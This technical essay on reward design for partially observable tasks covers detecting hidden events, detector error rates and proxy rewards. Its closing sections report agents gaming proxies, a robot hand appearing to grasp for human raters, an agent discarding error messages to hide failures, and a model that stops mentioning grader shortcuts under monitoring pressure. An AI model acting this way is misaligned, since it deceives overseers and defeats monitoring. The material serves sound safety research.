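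The designer first has to decide how the true labels record an event. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that hands a resource to a second agent. The run obeys a rule against acquiring a resource twice without releasing it if the log records the release before the second agent starts, but breaks the rule if the log records the release afterwards. In the mug task, a person might mark a fall when the mug leaves the gripper, while the detector reports it when the mug lands, so a correct report would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

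### Matching observations with different truth

To apply the determination test to recorded data, the designer compares single observations first and then whole histories. If two of them match but have different ground-truth labels, the event fails the test, unless one of the labels is a mistake.

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, search for similar pairs to find rewards that depend on the past. They define a reward conflict as two recorded steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Their program starts with a two-state reward machine and adds one state at a time until the machine can explain all the conflicts. This treats every conflict as missing memory. If two recordings match from the first step and then differ in reward, a deterministic machine is in the same state in both, so adding states cannot resolve the conflict. A penalty for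 an invisible crack could produce such a pair.

Finding no matching histories is weak evidence that the event is detectable. Suppose 2,000 recordings start in the same state and a random policy chooses among four actions. The recordings form about 2 million pairs, but on average only about two pairs share their first ten actions. It is very unlikely that any pair shares its first 20.

With a simulator, the designer can construct a pair instead of waiting for one. After a fall, the designer copies the simulator's state, marks the mug as cracked in one copy and intact in the other, and runs both copies with the same actions and random numbers. If the observations stay the same to the end of the episode, the observation history does not determine the event. Both copies must be situations that can happen. If only a fall can crack a mug, a cracked mug that never fell would give a misleading result.

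Camera images rarely match exactly, so the designer has to look for similar ones. Each similar pair still needs to be checked, because a hairline crack may change only a few pixels and have no effect on the similarity measure.

### Two classifiers and two gaps

The second step estimates how much each source of information helps. Suppose the mug falls in 30% of the recorded episodes and 40% of falls crack it. The robot always picks the mug up again and ends the episode with it in the shut box. The final image is the same in every episode, even though the mug is cracked in 12% of them.

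The table shows the best result a classifier could achieve with each input. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability the classifier gives the true answer, so lower is better.

| Input | Best estimate of the probability of a crack | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| final image | 0.12 in every episode | 88% | 0.37 |
| observation history | 0.4 after a fall, 0 otherwise | 88% | 0.20 |
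| simulator state | 1 or 0 | 100% | 0 |

The history lowers the log loss from 0.37 to 0.20, a reduction that memory can provide. The remaining 0.20 is due to information that the robot never received. The history does not improve accuracy, because "not cracked" is still the more likely answer after a fall.

If the history classifier does as well as the classifier given the simulator state, only memory is missing, and a machine state or a detector that takes the history as input can provide it. If the history classifier does badly, a matching pair of histories from the first step can confirm that missing information, rather than poor training, is the cause.

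The closest published precedent, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025), compares agents rather than classifiers. It calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more state information perform better when other factors are roughly equal. Its examples include Battleship, in which the player fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. One agent might see only whether its last shot hit, a second might see a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third might also see the ships' positions. Memory can let the first agent perform as well as the second, but often not as well as the third.

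Such gaps can have other causes. Tao and colleagues found that, in simulated walking robots with some readings hidden, recurrent agents often outperformed memoryless agents that had every reading. Network size and the number of parallel simulators also changed the results. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) therefore measures a "memory bias", the change in performance that a memory network causes on a fully observable task, which needs no memory.

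The same control works for event classifiers. The designer can train both classifiers on "lid shut", since every image shows whether the lid is shut, and any difference between them then comes from the networks or the training. The designer can also use the history network for both classifiers and blank out the earlier steps for one of them. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) similarly tests whether missing information causes errors in AI agents by fixing a task and varying the agent's access to earlier results.

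Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, give a statistical test of whether the state needs more history. It checks whether earlier observations and actions help to predict the next observation once the current ones are known. If they do, the designer adds one more past step to the state and repeats the test. If the state still fails after many steps have been added, Shi and colleagues recommend treating the task as partially observable. The test measures how much history matters for prediction in general, not whether the history determines a particular event. A crack that never affects a later observation or reward would not make the state fail the test, although no detector could find the crack.

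### Measuring the detector's errors

The designer needs both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of true cases that the detector reports.

Testing a detector for a rare event takes many recordings. If 300 episodes contain nine drops and the detector finds all nine, its true hit rate could be as low as 72%, since a detector with that rate would find all nine 5% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent steps in which no drop occurs and the detector reports none. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the designer should spread the measurements over many episodes.

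The rates may change once the robot has learned the task. A robot that moves at random may drop the mug in plain view, while a trained robot may hold it where the gripper hides it from the camera. The designer therefore has to measure the rates again on episodes from the trained policy. Those episodes may contain too few drops to measure the hit rate, so the designer can also use the earlier recordings or cause some drops on purpose.

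### Rare events and long episodes

A detector with low error rates can still give reports that are usually wrong. The coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues is right 99% of the time, but when it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%. Coffee is in 2 of the 108 cells, so the odds before the report are 1 to 53. The report multiplies them by 0.99/0.01 = 99, which gives odds of 99 to 53.

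By the same formula, raising the hit rate to 100% barely changes the probability, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to about 95%. Adding a second report with independent errors would instead raise it above 99%. The office occupies a single cell, so an equally good sensor leaves a probability of only 48%.

The starting odds depend on the policy. The figure of 2 in 108 applies to a robot that is equally likely to be in any cell. If a trained robot spends a tenth of its steps at a coffee machine, a report from the same sensor is right 92% of the time. Training makes reports less reliable for an event that the robot learns to avoid. Suppose a detector reports a drop in 95% of the episodes that contain one and in 2% of those that do not. If a random policy drops the mug in 30% of episodes, 95% of the reports are right. If the trained policy drops it in 1% and the detector's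 error rates stay the same, only 32% are right.

Small errors also accumulate over long episodes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, a 500-step episode without a drop produces at least one false report with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A machine that enters a permanent failure state at the first report would therefore wrongly mark about 39% of clean episodes as failed. If the mug really falls in 5% of episodes and the detector catches 95% of falls, the mug never fell in about 89% of the episodes that the machine marks as failed. To wrongly fail only 1% of clean episodes, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000 steps. Confirming a rate that low would take about 150,000 independent clean steps without a false alarm.

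Requiring two reports in a row would lower the share of wrongly failed episodes from 39% to about 0.05%, but only if the errors are independent. It would also miss a fall that lasts a single step.

If errors are not independent, the error rate per step is a poor guide to how many episodes contain an error. An average of 0.1% per step could mean that half of the clean episodes contain one false report each, or that one clean episode in a thousand has a false report at every step. The designer should therefore also count the clean episodes that contain at least one false report.

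### Keeping only the events that fit the data

Some robot planning systems reject proposed events that do not fit recorded data. They use events, called predicates, to predict when a skill such as "stack" will succeed. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, a vision-language model often proposes more than 100 predicates after seeing a few demonstrations, and labels each one in every recorded state. A search program then repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves a score for planning on the demonstrations, and stops when the improvement becomes too small.

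Without this selection, the method failed entirely because the learned rules overfitted the demonstrations. Letting the vision-language model choose the predicates also gave worse results. In a burger-making task, the model kept useful predicates such as "cooked" and "chopped" but added redundant or inconsistent ones such as "raw" and "available".

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates and has the robot try its skills. It looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that the current predicates do not distinguish. It shows this pair to a model, GPT-5 in the experiments, and asks for a predicate that separates them. It then learns new rules with the proposed predicate and keeps the predicate only if the rules give the right answer for a large enough share of all recorded attempts.

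The comparison in the table comes from 50 problems in a simulated kitchen. "Impossible" problems have no solution, and the robot should recognise this.

| Source of the predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| model proposes predicates in batches, without the pairs or the check | 23% | 2% | 63% |
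| simulator's own predicates, with true labels | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |

The simulator's predicates did badly on hard problems even though their labels were perfect, because none of them recorded whether an object had something on top of it.

Both systems select predicates by how useful they are for planning, not by checking each label against the truth. A useless predicate can also fit a small data set by chance. If 100 proposed predicates were true or false at random, there would be a 79% chance that at least one exactly matched the outcomes of six attempts. With 20 attempts, the chance would be about 0.01%. The designer should therefore check the chosen events on episodes that were not used to select them. Even a well-chosen predicate can be labeled wrongly at test time, which caused every failure in the real-world tests of *From Pixels to Predicates*.

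Hidden events are a more basic problem. Yang and colleagues assume that the world is deterministic and fully observable, and *From Pixels to Predicates* assumes that all objects are observable in every state. Suppose SkillWrapper's robot fills two mugs that look identical, and only one leaks. The algorithm would request a predicate that separates the two images, but no correct one exists. As written, it keeps requesting predicates while such a pair remains, so it could reject every proposal or, if the data set is small, accept an accidental difference such as the lighting. In a partially observable world, the designer would need a rule for when to give up on a pair, and the matching pairs from the first step of the test could supply one.

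### Leaving a fact unknown

A detector can also answer "unknown". *From Pixels to Predicates* allows this answer from its vision-language model but counts it as false, so the result depends on how the designer words the event. If the model cannot see whether a mug is cracked, the mug passes when the event is "mug cracked" and fails when it is "mug intact", because both events count as false.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) keeps "unknown" as a separate value. The grounder, which turns observations into facts, may record a fact as true only if an observation directly supports it. Otherwise the fact stays unknown. A second store, kept separate from these records, holds a language model's predictions about unknown facts.

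When a possible plan depends on an unknown fact, the system predicts the probability that the fact is true. If the prediction is close to 0.5 or very uncertain, the agent investigates, for example by opening a container. If the prediction is confident, the system uses it only to discard unpromising plans. Before the agent acts on a plan, a verifier checks it against the grounded facts alone. The system never uses one prediction as input to another, so one wrong guess cannot reinforce another.

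Qu proves that the probability of choosing an infeasible plan is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the facts the agent has grounded since the start. With ten facts, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 0.9, even if the errors are correlated. The proof assumes that the initial facts are correct and that the verifier never approves an infeasible plan when the facts it uses are correct. A grounder that consistently misreads an image would violate the first assumption.

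The system succeeded on 98.7% of 134 household tasks, about the same as the best earlier system at 98.3%. The ablation is better evidence for the design, because removing the verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and made the agent replan more often. However, investigating uses up some of the 50 steps allowed per task, and an action such as opening a container changes the environment.

Barke and Murali describe a similar rule for software agents, which requires any belief an agent acts on to follow from its observable history. Another of their rules forbids acting on a belief that later evidence has contradicted. Neither rule is enough if a fact changes out of sight. For example, if a person takes the mug out through the back flap, the store may still contain "mug in box".

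### What each repair changes

Adding missing memory doesn't change the task, but adding missing information requires a larger change. The next table compares five repairs for the example in which 30% of mugs fall and 12% crack. It assumes that a new sound sensor would detect 90% of cracks and give a false alarm for 5% of falls that don't crack the mug, and that the robot would find 95% of cracks by filling the mug with water, with no false alarms.

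| Repair | Episodes judged wrongly | What changes in the task |
|---|---|---|
| none; every mug counts as sound | 12%, all with cracked mugs | nothing |
| add a sound sensor | 2.1% | the information available |
| add an inspection: the robot fills each dropped mug | 0.6% | the robot's actions and the length of the episode |
| allow "unknown" after a fall | none, but 30% get no verdict | the labels, and the machine that reads them |
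| reword the event as "mug dropped" | 18%, all with sound mugs | the goal |
| leave it to an evaluator who fills every mug at the end | none, if the evaluator's test is perfect | when the reward arrives and who decides it |

Adding a sensor preserves the goal and needs no extra action, but the designer has to decide where to send the reading. If it goes only to the detector, the reward becomes more accurate, but the robot may still be unable to distinguish a cracked mug from an intact one. If the robot will need the reading after training, the sensor has to stay on the robot.

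The robot needs a reason to inspect. The machine can require an inspection after every fall, but the robot then spends time inspecting in 30% of episodes. Rewriting the reward in terms of what the robot knows can also encourage inspection, with the drawbacks described earlier.

A designer who allows "unknown" must choose a reward for it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a mug shown to be sound and 0 for one shown to be cracked, and a perfect test reduces the reward by 0.05. A dropped mug is sound with probability 0.6, so testing it earns 0.55 on average. The robot then does better by testing the mug if "unknown" earns less than 0.55, and by leaving it untested if "unknown" earns more.

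Rewording the event makes it easy to detect but changes the goal, and the 18% in the table are errors only under the original goal. The robot would learn to avoid harmless drops as well as harmful ones, which may be acceptable if drops are always undesirable. The designer should rerun the whole test on the new wording, because the reworded event may also depend on something hidden.

Prob-IRM already relies on a known outcome for each episode, so there is published precedent for using an evaluator at the end. The evaluator needs a test that reveals the event, because a crack isn't visible from outside the shut box. The robot receives no signal about the crack until the end, although the machine can still reward visible progress along the way.

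A designer can combine repairs to reduce the work they require. If the detector marks only dropped mugs as "unknown", the evaluator fills only 300 mugs per 1,000 episodes instead of all 1,000, and every episode still gets a correct verdict as long as the detector catches every fall.

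## Agents that satisfy the proxy instead of the hidden event

A proxy is an observable condition that a designer checks or rewards in place of the intended event, such as "no mug in view" for "mug in the shut box". An agent can satisfy the proxy without the event happening. The cause and the fix depend on where the agent's training reward comes from.

| Case | Source of the training reward | What goes wrong | What the designer sees |
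|---|---|---|---|
| false belief | the true event | the agent misjudges what has happened | a lower reward than the task allows |
| rewarded proxy | an observable condition | the condition holds without the event | a high reward and few real successes |
| partly informed evaluator | a person's judgement | the person misjudges what they did not see | high ratings, and perhaps no sign of failure |

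### A false belief under a true reward

The gold-digging robot and the reversing car both acted on false beliefs, but neither was rewarded for holding them. The robot received its reward only for real gold, and the car received a penalty whenever it had run a red light, so their mistakes were as bad for the agents as for the designers.

Training on the true reward did not remove the mistake, partly because of how the agents learned. Li and colleagues estimated the value of each of the gold-digging robot's actions as an average over machine states, weighted by the belief. Under independent belief updating (IBU), each further dig at the same doubtful cell raised the belief in "has gold", although the real chance stayed the same. A weighted average can assign the same value before and after such a dig only if having gold and not having gold are valued equally, and then the belief would be useless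 even when it was right. The robot's input also recorded which cells it had dug, but the formula was so simple that the robot could do little to correct the error with that record. The robot that updated its belief only on the first dig used the same formula and went on to dig at several cells, so the difference came from the belief.

The car had a weak signal to learn from, because the penalty arrived only when the car got home and the discount factor was 0.97. If home is 30 steps from the intersection, the penalty is discounted to 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of its full size at the moment of crossing.

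### Standing in five columns instead of entering a room

Creus Castanver and colleagues published an "entered goal room" event whose detector tests only whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid. Satisfying this proxy earns reward directly. In the last stage of the task, the event earns 0.3 and ends the machine's rewards, while picking up the ball first, which is the real goal, earns 1.

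If the map's goal room fills exactly those columns, the function is correct, and the only oddity is that walking in to get the ball usually forfeits the machine's reward of 1. If the columns lie in another room, the agent can collect 0.3 by standing somewhere irrelevant.

Suppose the columns are close by, the ball is elsewhere, and the agent's current chance of getting the ball is q. Getting the ball also earns the environment's own reward, taken here as 1. Ignoring discounting, the expected return is 0.3 + q for visiting the columns first and 2q for going straight for the ball, so the agent learns to visit the columns only while it is unskilled enough that q is below 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the columns one step away, even an agent certain of getting the ball would prefer to visit the columns first if the ball were more than about 120 steps away.

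Two features of the set-up limit the damage. First, the machine gives the 0.3 reward only once. If a one-state machine gave it at every step, standing in the columns forever would have a discounted return of 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. Second, the agent can still get the environment's reward by fetching the ball afterwards, whereas training on the machine's reward alone would give it no reason to do so.

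The proxy did no lasting harm in training. Creus Castanver and colleagues plotted the machine's reward and the true success rate separately for this task. The agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and then its success rate rose sharply. If it had settled for the columns, the machine's reward would have risen while the success rate stayed flat. Plotting both is an easy check wherever the designer can measure true success.

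The same group's robot-arm agents had a different problem. The detector identified the grasp correctly, but the agents did not move the object to its target because of the sizes of the rewards.

### Why a correct belief leaves nothing to gain by looking

A designer who cannot detect an event with certainty could reward the agent for changes in the event's probability, as Prob-IRM and RM-VLM do. If the belief about the event is correct, the agent cannot exploit this reward by looking for evidence that raises the probability instead of making the event happen.

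Let X be a hidden fact that stays fixed for the episode, such as whether a dropped mug is intact. Let hₜ be the observation history and

bₜ = Pr(X is true | hₜ)

the belief at step t. At each step the agent receives bₜ − bₜ₋₁. Suppose it now takes some action a, such as turning the mug under a lamp, that does not change X. The average of the next belief over the possible observations o is

Σ Pr(o | hₜ, a) × Pr(X is true | hₜ, a, o) = Σ Pr(X is true and o | hₜ, a) = Pr(X is true | hₜ, a).

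The first equality is the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one observation occurs. The agent chose a using only hₜ, and a does not affect X, so the last expression equals Pr(X is true | hₜ), which is bₜ. The expected reward for the step is therefore zero for every action. Since this holds at every step, neither discounting nor stopping after a lucky reading changes the result.

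Suppose 60% of dropped mugs are intact. Looking under the lamp reveals a crack in 80% of cracked mugs and shows a false crack on 10% of intact mugs. The robot's belief that the mug is intact rises to 0.87 if it sees no crack, which happens with probability 0.62, and falls to 0.16 if it sees one, which happens with probability 0.38. The average belief after looking is 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 ≈ 0.60, the same as before.

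The argument extends to events that the agent can still bring about. At each step, Parac and Ardon use all the labels so far to compute the expected total reward the machine has given, and they reward the agent with the change in that total. This is the machine's ordinary reward if the belief is certain throughout. If the belief is uncertain but correct, the agent's expected reward at each step equals the expected true reward for that step, by the same calculation. The agent then gains from making the event more likely, but not from merely making it look that way.

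When the reward changes in proportion to the robot's belief, looking does not raise the expected reward, so the robot has no direct reason to inspect anything. If a look takes effort, the robot will look only when the result would change what it does next. A reward with a cut-off can give it a direct reason to look. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when its belief exceeds 0.8, and its belief starts at 0.60. It receives nothing if it stands still, but a single look earns the reward with probability 0.62.

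### When looking pays

The proof requires the belief to be correct given everything the agent knows. The next table shows four cases that violate this condition, with the same lamp and the same mugs, 60% of which are intact. In each case, the program that computes the belief still assumes that the lamp reveals 80% of cracks and that every look is independent.

| What is different | Average belief in "intact" afterwards |
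|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 |
| the lamp really reveals only 50% of cracks | 0.69 |
| every repeated look gives the same result, and the robot repeats only favourable looks | up to 0.68 |
| the robot has learned to hold the mug at an angle that reveals 20% of cracks | 0.77 |
| the robot already knows which mugs are cracked and looks only at intact ones | 0.72 |

In every row except the first, the robot earns reward on average although no more mugs are intact than before.

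**The model must be correct.** It needs the lamp's true detection rate and a complete list of possible explanations. RM-VLM's rule that a cube out of view is in the drawer leaves out any other hiding place. If there were a closer one, an agent rewarded for "cube in drawer" would learn to put the cube there every time, and every report of success would be false.

**Errors must not repeat.** Looking twice from the same place often gives the same mistake twice, and a belief that counts both looks as fresh evidence will drift. IBU violates this premise in an extreme way. If the belief in "has gold" is b, another dig at the doubtful cell changes it to b + 0.3(1 − b), which is an increase whenever b is below 1. No result can lower the belief, so the gain is certain. After the first dig, nine more would raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.97 and earn 0.67 if the reward followed the belief. Li and colleagues'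 robot dug repeatedly by mistake, but a robot rewarded this way would be right to do so, given its reward.

The kitchen agent that wandered outside the kitchen also received no reward for its false belief. If it were rewarded for changes in belief, wandering would become the easiest way to get reward.

RM-VLM's update is better protected, because unfavourable reports can lower its belief. But it counts repeated misreadings of the same closed drawer as new evidence. If those misreadings are more common in certain arrangements of the scene, an agent could learn to keep the scene in one of those arrangements to earn reward.

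**The detector's error rates must be estimated from episodes of the policy being trained.** Parac and Ardon estimate them from recorded episodes of a different policy. A rate that is correct on average over those recordings can be badly wrong in the places that a trained agent seeks out. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% in the recordings but 60% in one corner of the room, and detects 90% of true events everywhere. If an agent starts with a belief of 0.10 that the event has happened, looks once from that corner and updates using the 1% rate, its average belief rises to 0.58. With the correct rate for the corner, the average would stay at 0.10. Training makes the error worse because each false report earns reward, which makes the agent more likely to return to that corner.

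The last row of the table concerns an agent that receives information not used by the program that computes its belief. In RM-VLM, the policy receives both the image and the belief, but the program updates the belief from the labels alone. A policy could therefore learn to recognise a crack that the detector misses, and avoid the lamp whenever it sees one. The result of each look would still be genuine and the error rates correct, but the choice of when to look would be biased. Computing the belief from everything the policy receives would prevent this bias but make inference much harder.

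### Rewards from vision-language models

Vision-language models make convenient proxies because a designer can describe the goal in a sentence. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested one, CLIP, which represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. At each step, the agent's reward was the similarity between the current image and a description of the finished task, adjusted with a description of an agent that had achieved nothing. Agents trained this way made no progress on any of three grid-world tasks.

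One of the descriptions was of an agent that had picked up both keys and opened both doors. Which keys an agent has held depends on its history, so the current image may not show it. Creus Castanver and colleagues instead suspect that the failure occurred because such models reason poorly about space and have rarely seen images as abstract as these grids. The failure alone is not evidence that the agent exploited the similarity score. An agent that had found high-scoring images without succeeding at the task would also make no progress, so only comparing the score with true success could distinguish exploitation from the suspected cause.

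Rewarding an agent when a model judges the whole task complete can also work worse than using no reward. Parac and Ardon compared this method with imitation of the recorded behaviour, which uses no reward. When the agent had to visit three triangles in order, imitation succeeded 22% of the time and the agent with the model's success labels 14%. In the repeated version of the task, imitation completed 34% as many cycles as an agent with true labels, while the agent with the model's labels completed 9% as many. On the robot task of opening a drawer and window, where the final image shows the result, the agent with the model's labels did better than imitation, at 73% to 60%.

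Estimates of progress can also mislead an agent. For a goal such as "on a red object and on a circle", RM-VLM's optional progress term takes the smaller of two estimates, one for reaching something red and one for reaching a circle. An agent between a red triangle and a blue circle is close to both, so its estimated progress is high even if the red circle is far away. Parac and Ardon found that this overestimate sometimes produced a misleading reward. The agent cannot collect this reward indefinitely, because the term is based on changes in estimated progress, and the agent loses the reward when it moves away. This technique, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged even if the estimates are wrong, though wrong estimates can slow learning.

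None of these experiments tests exploitation directly. An agent can learn to exploit a detector only if the detector makes mistakes and the agent is free to look for them. Most of RM-VLM's policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could favour recorded actions that the detector had wrongly rewarded but could not try new ones. The rest learned by acting in GeoGrid, where the detector's labels were almost 100% correct, so there were very few mistakes to exploit. A more informative test would let an agent learn by acting with the label "window fully open", which was wrong in 41% of frames.

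Li and colleagues' test of GPT-4o has a similar limit. They asked the model for the colour of the car's cell in the traffic task, and it tracked the machine state nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels. But they used 100 episodes from a random policy and did not train an agent on GPT-4o's answers. A car that learned to cross in reverse would hide the light's colour much more often than a random driver does.

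Parac and Ardon measured a benefit from their belief update when labels are noisy. When they flipped 5% of the labels in GeoGrid, trusting every label put the machine in the wrong state in 75% of episodes of the six-object task and 64% of episodes of the task with forbidden triangles. The belief update raised success from 0.16 to 0.52 on the first task and from 0.42 to 0.79 on the second. However, the flips were random and independent, so the agent could not seek them out. The zero-gain argument applies best in that situation, and the benefit could be much smaller against errors that depend on where the agent goes.

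### An evaluator who sees only the log

When a person judges the episode, the proxy is whatever convinces that person. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's comparisons of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

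Lang and colleagues (2024) give a general account of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A person sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about which state sequence s produced it. In the paper's worked examples, this belief includes only state sequences that would produce o. The person judges the episode by its expected return under that belief. Training on these judgements favours the policy with the highest judged return, which may not be the policy with the highest true return.

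An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which the judged return exceeds the true one, or 0 if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher judged return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. It gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression.

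Deceptive inflation and overjustification together cover every case in which the evaluator prefers a worse policy to the best one. For any policy, the average judged return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. If the preferred policy has a higher judged return and a lower true return than the best policy, it must also have a larger difference between the two returns. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher (deceptive inflation) or its underestimation error lower (overjustification).

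In one of their examples, a software agent installs a driver and may then try to install a second program. The person sees only the log. The agent can run the second installation normally or with a command that discards error messages. If it discards the messages and the installation fails, the log shows nothing after the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let p be the probability the person assigns to a hidden error when they see such a log.

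Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 1, failure −2 and stopping 0. Success always appears in the log.

| What the agent does | True return | Judged, p = 0 | Judged, p = 0.5 | Judged, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops after the driver | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| tries openly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| tries with errors hidden | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

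Stopping is the best choice, but it does not get the highest rating at any value of p. A trusting person (p = 0) rewards hidden failures, which is deceptive inflation. A person who assumes the worst (p = 1) treats an agent that stopped as one that failed, so the agent does better to attempt a risky installation than to leave an empty log, which is overjustification. At p = 0.5, the hidden attempt shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

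The person cannot solve this by matching p to the agent's behaviour either. If the agent always stops, an empty log never hides an error, so the right value of p is 0, but hidden attempts then become the best-rated choice. If the agent always hides its errors, the right value is 1, and stopping becomes the worst-rated choice. The same problem arises when someone measures a detector's error rates on one policy and uses them to train another.

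Changing the log works better than changing how suspicious the person is. If the system records every error regardless of the agent's commands, the log is empty only when the agent stopped. The person can then tell from their observations whether the event occurred, so stopping earns a judged return of 0 and both kinds of attempt earn −0.5. The white lines in the robot hand's scene similarly gave the evaluators better information instead of requiring more care from them.

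### Training pressure on written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, an evaluator can observe that reasoning as well as the answer. The hidden event may be that the model took a shortcut, satisfying the automatic grader without properly solving the problem, and the model often mentions this openly in its reasoning. If training penalises such mentions, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

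Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The quoted passage estimates the effect of training on the written reasoning, using an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
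| share of shortcuts taken without a mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the first measure tracks the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those that were mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were still visible to someone who read the reasoning.

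Google also examined a comparable run after removing the grader's access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It does not show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which could have happened as the model learned more about the grader. Hiding the reasoning from the grader would help preserve it as evidence but would not by itself stop the shortcuts, so training would still need some other way to detect them.
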